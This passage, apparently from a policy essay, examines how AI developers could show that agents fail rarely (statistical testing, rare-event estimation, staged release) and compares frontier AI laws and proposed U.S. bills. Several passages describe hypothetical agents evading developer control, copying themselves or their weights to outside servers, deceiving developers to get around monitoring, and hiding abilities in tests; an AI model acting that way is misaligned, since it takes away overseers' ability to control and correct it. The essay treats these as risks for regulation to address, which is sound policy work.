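If the vendor's customers generate 1,000 repairs a day, a run of 300,000 takes 300 days, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. The old repairs count as evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two versions fail in the same ways. Littlewood and Strigini were wary even of bug fixes, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the fixed program for a long time.

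Finally, the rule assumes that the tester notices every failure. If an automated judge catches only half of them, the vendor needs twice as many clean tests.

### Evidence from before the test

Developers can object more strongly to Strigini's other condition, that operation without failures is the only evidence. They usually know something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the test results. For example, an agent that differs only slightly from one that has run well for two years warrants more confidence than a completely new one.

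Littlewood and Strigini favoured the Bayesian approach and used it to calculate how much confidence a test could add. Suppose a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but testers can run it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, an observer could reach 50% after a failure-free test only by believing beforehand that the chance was already 46%. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior belief.

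A developer's track record provides only limited evidence that its next system will be reliable enough. If all n systems that a company has built with its method were reliable enough, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Few AI companies could show even ten, since nobody has established that their earlier models met such a standard.

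### Making failures common enough to count

Engineers test a bridge by overloading it, because a bridge that holds twice its normal traffic will almost certainly hold the normal amount. Stress tests find bugs in software, but passing one doesn't show that the software will handle easier cases. Software has no single quantity like weight that pushes it steadily towards failure, so an agent may handle a very hard repair and then fail on an easy one.

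Importance sampling is a partial way around this for language models, because a tester with access to the model can calculate the probability of any output. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, collects the failures, and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10 in the altered model and 1 in 100,000 in the original counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting.

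Researchers have extended these methods quickly in 2026. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated rates as low as one in a billion. For the most easily verified events with rates below one in ten million, its method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain counting. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered and devotes more of the testing to unfinished outputs that seem to be heading for a failure.

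*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows most clearly what such a method gains and assumes. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, extra training to write programs that compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs typically produced no unsafe code, which was not enough to establish a failure rate. Their method takes the change that the safety training made to the model's word probabilities, then reverses and exaggerates it until the failure is common. In their main example, 1,024 runs of the exaggerated model produced 124 failures. The researchers use the probabilities of those outputs to estimate how quickly failures become rarer as the exaggeration shrinks, then extend that trend back to the real model.

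For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the 3/p rule requires 300,000 runs without a failure, and somebody has to judge every run. ALE needed 1,024 judged runs, plus about 2,600 unjudged runs in the simpler tests. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

ALE's main assumption is that the trend stays regular all the way back to the real model. When it didn't, one estimate was five times too high and another was eight times too low, which is the more dangerous error. Importance sampling does not need a regular trend, but the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. In one coding task it failed in different ways, and the weighted estimate was about 77 times too low. The researchers discovered this by comparing the results with failures they had collected from the real model. Without those failures, an auditor would have had no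 direct way of knowing.

Both methods also require the tester to name the failure in advance, recognise it reliably and have access to the model's probabilities. The evidence so far comes from small models and mostly short outputs. Long agent runs are harder because the weights multiply at every step and small discrepancies grow, as Yang and colleagues explain. A regulator could reasonably use such an estimate to reject a model or order more tests. It is weaker grounds for approval, since an estimate that is usually within a factor of three does not provide a 95% bound.

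### Near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study near misses in language models, much as air safety investigators study planes that almost collided. They test models made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers work. A refused request can still be a near miss if the model had, say, a 2% chance of complying. They measure this chance for every request in a test set, then use the pattern among the ten highest values to predict the worst case in a much larger set.

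When the researchers forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from only 900, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all their misuse tests, the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test set. The forecasts assume that test requests and real requests come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model, and both assumptions were already in doubt.

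### Gradual release

Kalra and Paddock concluded that uncertainty about driverless cars would persist whatever companies did before release. They recommended running pilot studies and scheduling reviews of regulations so that the rules could change as evidence came in. AI developers can also run pilots by giving an agent to a few customers, watching it closely and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. The agent does real tasks in a pilot, which solves much of the problem of unrealistic tests.

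Expanding an agent's use in stages doesn't by itself make a failure less likely. Suppose a developer has no other evidence and doubles the agent's total use at each stage. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, every stage has an even chance of bringing the first failure, however long the agent has already run without one. With steps of 10%, the chance falls to 9% per stage, but growing tenfold still carries a 90% chance of a failure along the way. Small steps help by exposing fewer customers before somebody notices the failure.

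That trade-off is reasonable if the failure is a lost database that the company can restore, but not if it is a catastrophe, because the first failure is the event the law is supposed to prevent. If the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance per year, as in the example from Buhl and colleagues, the 3/p rule requires 30 million years of operation without a failure.

### Asking less of the agent

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being almost perfect. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let operators assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate equipment.

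The maintenance agent's vendor could do the same, using 3,000 clean repairs to show that the agent deletes data less than once in 1,000 repairs, and 300 successful restorations to show that the backups fail less than once in 100. If the two failures are independent, the vendor can multiply these limits to get a limit of one permanent loss in 100,000 repairs. This takes 3,300 tests instead of 300,000, and gives about 90% confidence that both limits hold. Taking away the agent's permission to delete backups helps make the failures independent, but an agent that slowly corrupted customer records would still defeat both protections, because the backups would contain the corrupted records too.

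## What must AI developers show under the laws now in force?

The major laws on advanced AI mostly require large developers to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. None requires a developer to prove that its system fails less often than a stated rate. Three apply as of December 2026: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act. New York and Illinois have passed laws that start to take effect in January 2027. The U.S. federal government has only a voluntary programme for testing models before release, which an executive order created in June 2026.

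CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds that all of them include a safety plan, publication of that plan, risk assessment and risk reduction. The American bills that became law mostly resemble what leading companies already did, while stricter bills failed.

### Four kinds of duty

If these laws covered the maintenance agent, a duty to disclose a plan would require the vendor to publish how it tests for data loss, and a duty to follow that plan would require it to run those tests. A duty to assess risk would require it to work out how often the agent loses data. Only a duty to meet an external standard would hold the vendor to a limit someone else had set, such as one loss in 100,000 repairs.

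| Law | Takes effect | Publish a plan | Follow the plan | Assess risk | Meet an external limit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Summary, where necessary | Yes | Yes | No fixed limit, but the regulator can demand changes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | January 2026 | Yes | Yes | As the plan describes | No | $1 million per violation |
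| New York | January 2027 | Yes | Yes | As the plan describes | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | January 2027; plan and audit from January 2028 | Yes | Yes, with a yearly audit | As the plan describes | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea | January 2026 | No, reports to a ministry | Must run a risk management system | Yes | No | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

A vendor that builds an agent on someone else's model would probably have none of these duties, because they fall on whoever trains the model. Under the American laws, the vendor does not have to publish a safety plan, even though it chooses the agent's tools and permissions. The three American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵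 operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

### California's published plans

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they approach ten subjects. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these include how the developer defines the capabilities that could make a model catastrophically dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law lets each developer choose its own thresholds and sets no stricter ones. A developer could set its threshold so that a model counts as dangerous only when it can run a cyberattack from start to finish without help.

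The company must then comply with its own framework. It must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. It must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require it to use any. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

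Developers also use models internally, sometimes long before the public can. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. Developers submit these summaries through a confidential portal, along with reports of "critical safety incidents". They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

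Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The fine therefore gives them little reason to comply. Publicity may give them more, since a court finding that a company broke its own safety promises would embarrass it and could interest its investors and customers.

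### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks and transparency reports in New York and California as identical. But California's framework describes how a developer "approaches" each subject, while New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The New York wording could make it easier for a regulator to reject a vague plan.

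New York also requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write further rules. Developers need the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns them and whom to contact. This filing is closer to business registration than to aircraft licensing because it contains no evidence about safety.

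Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Developers must file disclosure statements from January 1, 2027, and publish frameworks from January 1, 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

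Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer may require that they be read on its premises and forbid copying. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report.

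Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a step from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which mostly means publishing a framework and following it. An auditor who thought a company's danger threshold was far too high could still truthfully report full compliance. The audit would catch a company that skipped tests it had promised, which outsiders cannot reliably detect under the California law.

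### How a company in Europe decides that a risk is acceptable

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

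The duties are broad, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes in more detail how to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The main attraction of signing is the Commission's promise of more trust and fewer requests for information.

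The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, explains how a signatory decides whether to go ahead with a model. The company divides each systemic risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. It describes the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when its models will reach a tier that none has yet reached. For each new model, the company identifies the risks, analyses them with tests and other evidence, and compares the results with its own criteria, leaving a margin for error. If the risk meets those criteria, it may release the model. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

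For example, a company might place a model in tier one if it can break into a poorly defended test network, and in tier two if it can also copy itself to an outside server and stay hidden for a week. Tier two might require a second system to check every action the model takes. If a new model passes the copying test once in ten attempts, the company has to decide whether that puts it in tier two. The Code requires the company to justify its decision, but doesn't specify a success rate that would place a model in that tier.

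A signatory must explain why its criteria are appropriate, which California does not require. It must also keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art" and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release. Unlike the FDA with a new drug, the AI Office does not have to approve the model before release, but it can challenge the signatory's reasoning afterwards.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require safeguards, impose fines, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). If a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

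For now, the office's "first tool of choice" is technical discussions with companies, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reserves its formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough. That is sensible while both sides are still learning what a good assessment looks like. But the public cannot see the discussions, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the office is raising standards or accepting whatever companies send it. Christoph also points out that the unit overseeing these models is small and that few independent evaluators are qualified to test them.

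### The external standards that Europe postponed

The AI Act comes closest to an external standard in its separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which are those with sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. These duties would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not one that repairs booking software. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. They would normally show compliance by following technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

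The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the standards were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027, and the EU has since postponed the main requirements, as the law firm WSGR reports. Even once the requirements apply, developers will have no numerical limit to meet. The Act requires the residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable", and for most systems the developer makes that judgment.

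None of these laws contains anything like the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these govern the audit, not the model. The American laws also require each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. A company could comply by describing a very modest approach, and there are few established standards for frontier models.

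### South Korea and the Paris Call

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet certain other criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, run a system for responding to accidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, for uses such as health care and energy, have further duties, including human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won, and a company can be fined for safety failures only if it ignores an order to correct them. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

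The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, has no penalties. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. A signatory can therefore comply without any outside testing if it never finds such testing appropriate.

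### "This agent will not evade its developer's control"

Suppose a large company trains a frontier model, turns it into an agent and announces that the agent will not evade the company's control. An informed lawmaker would want to know what counts as evasion, how likely it is, how sure the company is and under what conditions the claim holds.

California's law answers only part of the first question. Evading control counts as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no probability threshold for this. The company must explain in its framework how it assesses the risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. If the company commits in its framework to a week of tests in a simulated network, it must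 run them and publish a summary. It does not have to show that a week was long enough or that the agent didn't notice it was in a simulation.

The ban on misleading statements would also apply to the announcement. But the attorney general would have to prove in court that it was materially false or misleading, and a reasonable mistake made in good faith would be lawful. The burden of proof is therefore on the state, whereas for aircraft and medicines it is on the company.

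New York will require a more detailed account of the same tests. Its amended act uses a threshold of 50 people, like California's, although Levi and colleagues give it as 100. From 2028, an Illinois auditor will also check that the tests took place. South Korea's ministry would receive the results of the company's risk assessment.

A company that signed the European Code would have to do the most. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must examine, along with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company would have to describe how the agent might escape, test for those scenarios, estimate the risk and explain to the AI Office why it was acceptable. The office could then ask for access and run its own tests. This is the only one of these laws that would readily let a regulator reject the claim for weak evidence,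 without first showing that the company broke its own plan.

If the claim turned out to be wrong, the public might not find out. Suppose the agent copied itself to a server outside the company, and engineers deleted the copy two days later, before anyone was hurt. Under the three American laws, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape through a badly configured server might fit neither category, although it would be a serious near miss.

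The European Code covers a model that copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to an outside computer. The rules are less clear about when a company must report harm its agents cause elsewhere. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, LawAI traces the uncertainty to the Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes code for the programming language Ruby. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

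### Is transparency the right place to start?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that requiring transparency is the right first step while the technology is changing fast. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, makes a similar case. AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence. Governments can then check that evidence and use what they learn to write better rules. This eases the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late.

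The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has already aged badly. Only a handful of models exceeded it when it was set. By July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter were warning that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. If lawmakers had also written specific safety tests into the Act, those might have become outdated just as quickly. SB 53 tries to keep its main definitions current by having a state department recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

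The main objection is that companies still set their own thresholds. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants federal minimum standards that define when a safety framework is adequate, with independent checks on whether companies meet them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that oversight relies "almost entirely" on what developers choose to disclose. Its author has a stake in the argument because he helped develop a competing system of outside verifiers, but his description fits California's law fairly well.

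California also lets developers change their danger thresholds, even after a new model crosses one, as long as they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer could release the model before publishing the justification, but it would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time of release. Because the law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, strict and precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones.

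Supporters of transparency can reply that companies have a reason to avoid publishing weak thresholds. Journalists, rival companies and legislators can compare each threshold with others, and a company that lowers its standards has to say why. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but it holds only if readers can tell which thresholds are weak. That is hard when each company defines danger in its own terms and redacts the details it considers sensitive.

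Bailey's argument is a good reason to keep particular tests and numbers out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to leave the final judgement to the company. European companies also choose their own methods and thresholds, but a regulator can reject the result and revise its expectations without waiting for parliament to amend the law. Whether this works will depend on the AI Office having enough skilled staff and being willing to use its powers.

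Learning from disclosure also takes time and, like gradual release, offers little protection against a first catastrophe. *Trust but Verify* itself says that American AI law should not end with SB 53. California is due to start publishing summaries of safety incidents on January 1, 2027, New York a year later and Illinois a year after that. All three states will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, so readers will not be able to use the summaries to check any one developer's claims.

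## What do informed lawmakers now ask for?

Several members of Congress know enough about AI to see what a company's test results leave out. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has been studying for a master's in machine learning. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, studied computer science. All three have made proposals on AI safety. Most of their colleagues have no such training, and even these three depend on AI companies for much of what they know.

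### Where lawmakers get their information

A computer science degree isn't enough to know what an unreleased model can do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in the policy debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and the debate changed largely because of a company's description of its own product.

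Companies also offer lawmakers draft bills. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the main bill then before the House. He argued that the draft might even make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

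Companies decide what to tell lawmakers and when. What they disclose may well be accurate, and the news about Mythos made regulation more likely. But in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies.

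Some lawmakers have sought outside advice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appointed three professors and a former White House chief digital officer to advise on a review of the state's AI laws. Beyer and his co-sponsors are asking experts to comment on their draft. These advisers can explain the evidence, but they can't supply evidence that only the companies hold. That is partly why the 2026 proposals put so much emphasis on incident reports and outside assessment.

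### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a first draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. It covered topics ranging from AI literacy to international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

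The bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the duties increase with the developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A start-up with no revenue would not count as large, no matter how much it had spent on AI or how dangerous its model was.

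Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check that they had followed it. This resembles the Illinois law, except that the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Developers would still identify their own risk thresholds within those requirements.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are stricter than those of the states. The bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident whether or not it causes injury. If an agent copied itself to an outside server but hurt nobody, the company would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. State laws might leave such a near miss unreported. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers for a report require no harm. It adds that the government could see a lot but still act only on large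 events.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", including for models the company uses only internally. It would report to the company and the government at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to say what it was doing about any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough.

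This goes well beyond an audit of whether a company followed its own plan. But the July bill's fines of up to $1 million a day apply to a list of duties, such as hiring an IVO, giving it access and responding to its reports. Achieving acceptable mitigation is not on the list, so a company isn't fined for failing the assessment. It could receive a damning report, describe half-hearted improvements and have the IVO call them inadequate, all without breaking any of the listed duties.

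The bill does put some pressure on such a company. The company would have to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days, and the Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, so it would have a reason to be strict.

The Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before stopping a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. In California, by contrast, a robotaxi company whose permit is suspended over an imminent hazard has to show why the suspension should end. The Secretary's order could cover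 development and internal use as well as release, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for breaking it.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO's verdict would depend on one definition. Mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. If a model has one possible catastrophe, with probability p and loss L, and its expected benefits are B, the natural reading is that it passes when

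B > p × L

Suppose a company claims that its new model will bring $1 trillion in benefits, and everyone agrees that the model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $50 trillion, a little under half of the world's annual output. The expected loss is $500 billion, which is less than the claimed benefit, so the model passes. It would pass at any probability of catastrophe below 2%.

An IVO would struggle to tell whether the model's probability of causing a catastrophe was above or below 2%. Testing can't settle this, because the 3/p rule would require 150 complete deployments of the model without a catastrophe. The IVO would have to rely on expert judgement, and one careful expert might say 0.5% while another says 4%. The expected loss is $250 billion at 0.5% and $2 trillion at 4%, so whether the model passes depends on which expert the IVO believes.

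The benefits are just as uncertain. The company is the obvious source of any estimate, because its staff know what the model can do and it has probably already told investors that the product will transform the economy. The definition leaves open whose benefits count, over what period, and compared with what. If a rival already sells a similar model, most of the $1 trillion in benefits might occur without this one. If only half would be lost without it, B falls to $500 billion and the case is a tie.

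The test also requires a dollar value for deaths. The U.S. Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $14 million. At that value, a model with a 1% chance of killing a million people has an expected loss of $140 billion and passes easily. But if the IVO applies the same value to human extinction, the model fails unless its chance of causing extinction is below about 1 in 115,000. The test is therefore lax or extremely strict depending on which catastrophes the IVO takes seriously. Under the July bill, IVOs would propose their own metrics and methods for the Commerce Department to approve, so two licensed IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

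The bill also doesn't set a confidence level. The IVO has to decide whether mitigation is "adequate to ensure" that benefits outweigh risk, a phrase that could mean either more likely than not or almost certain. A company would much prefer the lower standard. The Commerce Department could choose between the two in its rules, and that choice might matter more than the definition.

Even with perfect numbers, the test has a serious flaw because it compares total benefits with total risk and ignores cheap ways of reducing the risk further. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, reducing the expected loss by $450 billion. The model already passes without the safeguard, and the IVO has to recommend only the corrective actions necessary to reach the acceptable level. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, would expect the operator to keep reducing a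 risk that people merely tolerate.

### A fixed ceiling

A law could instead set a maximum probability of catastrophe, whatever the benefits. If the invented model's 1% risk covers one year of use and the catastrophe would kill at least 1,000 people, that risk is 100,000 times the one-in-ten-million ceiling from Buhl and colleagues.

A ceiling removes the company's incentive to exaggerate benefits. It also protects people who would bear the risk without sharing in the profits. Under the benefit test, a company can justify more risk to the public by promising more economic growth, and the most ambitious models would be allowed the most risk.

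But a ceiling is hard to apply because nobody can currently show that a frontier model's annual risk is below one in ten million. A regulator would have to either reject every model or accept guesses. A ceiling could also block a somewhat dangerous model that would prevent greater harm, for instance by finding treatments during a pandemic. And it would allow a useless model with a risk just below the ceiling, although there is no reason to run any risk for it.

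*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, avoids some of these calculations. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The proposal models this scale on the Energy Department's categories of nuclear hazard and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A laboratory working with a deadly virus must have the airlocks and filters its level requires, but it doesn't calculate whether its research is worth the risk of an outbreak.

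An inspector could check such safeguards much more easily than a probability. The agencies would still have to work out which capabilities belong at which level, and a model that hid its abilities in tests could be placed at the wrong level. The agencies would also need evidence that the safeguards work. The proposal gives them six months to publish the levels, which seems optimistic, since Europe missed its deadline for technical standards on much more conventional systems.

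### Medicines are judged this way too

Defenders of the benefit test can point to the FDA, which weighs each drug's benefits against its risks. Few people think the agency should set one maximum risk of death for all medicines. Ignoring benefits would deny people treatments they need, and blocking a useful AI model could also lead to deaths.

This is a good argument for considering benefits, but it is less convincing as a defence of this particular test. The FDA gets its numbers from trials that measure benefits and side effects in the same patients, while the IVO would have a forecast of economic benefits and an estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened. The FDA also makes the decision itself and can refuse approval. Under the July bill, a company could keep selling a model that failed the test unless the risk was imminent.

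The people at risk also differ. A cancer patient accepts a drug's dangers in the hope of getting better, usually after a doctor has explained them. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have chosen to take the risk. A closer comparison would be a drug with a 1% chance of killing a million strangers, and it is hard to imagine any regulator approving that drug for its benefits to patients.

Lawmakers could combine the two standards by setting a maximum level of risk that applies whatever the benefits, and weighing costs and benefits below it. American nuclear regulation works roughly this way. A plant must provide adequate protection regardless of cost, and the regulator can generally demand further improvements to existing plants only if they bring a substantial benefit that justifies the expense. For AI, a maximum would at least prevent developers from using optimistic sales forecasts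 to justify the risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

Daniel King, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses IVOs to judge each developer's framework instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That lets the methods improve as models change. His argument is persuasive for test methods, but the amount of risk the public should bear changes much more slowly, so Congress could set that amount in law and leave the methods to the IVOs.

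### Demands for standards that the government sets

In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation called for the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards. The signatories also asked for compulsory independent audits and for Congress to let states go further. They argued that voluntary disclosure reveals only what companies choose to share, and cited whistleblower accounts and the summer's incidents with AI agents. The letter does not specify how strict the standards should be.

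The same is largely true of the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Beyer released on November 19 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, and would give the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, at least in spirit. But a developer's safety work can be thorough and still reach the wrong conclusion, so the effect would depend on whether a regulator could reject it.

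Maria Cantwell of Washington is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and likely to lead it after her party's victory in the midterm elections. On October 7 she released a framework of six principles covering catastrophic risks and other harms from AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasises the role she wants the federal government to have in testing. Government testers could give Congress information that doesn't depend on what companies choose to reveal, which may be useful even before anyone agrees on what standard a system must meet to pass.

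Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, goes furthest. His MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug companies do before selling a medicine. A developer with inconclusive evidence of safety would presumably have to wait, although that depends on how the law would require the regulator to treat such cases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

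### Shutdown and self-improvement in California

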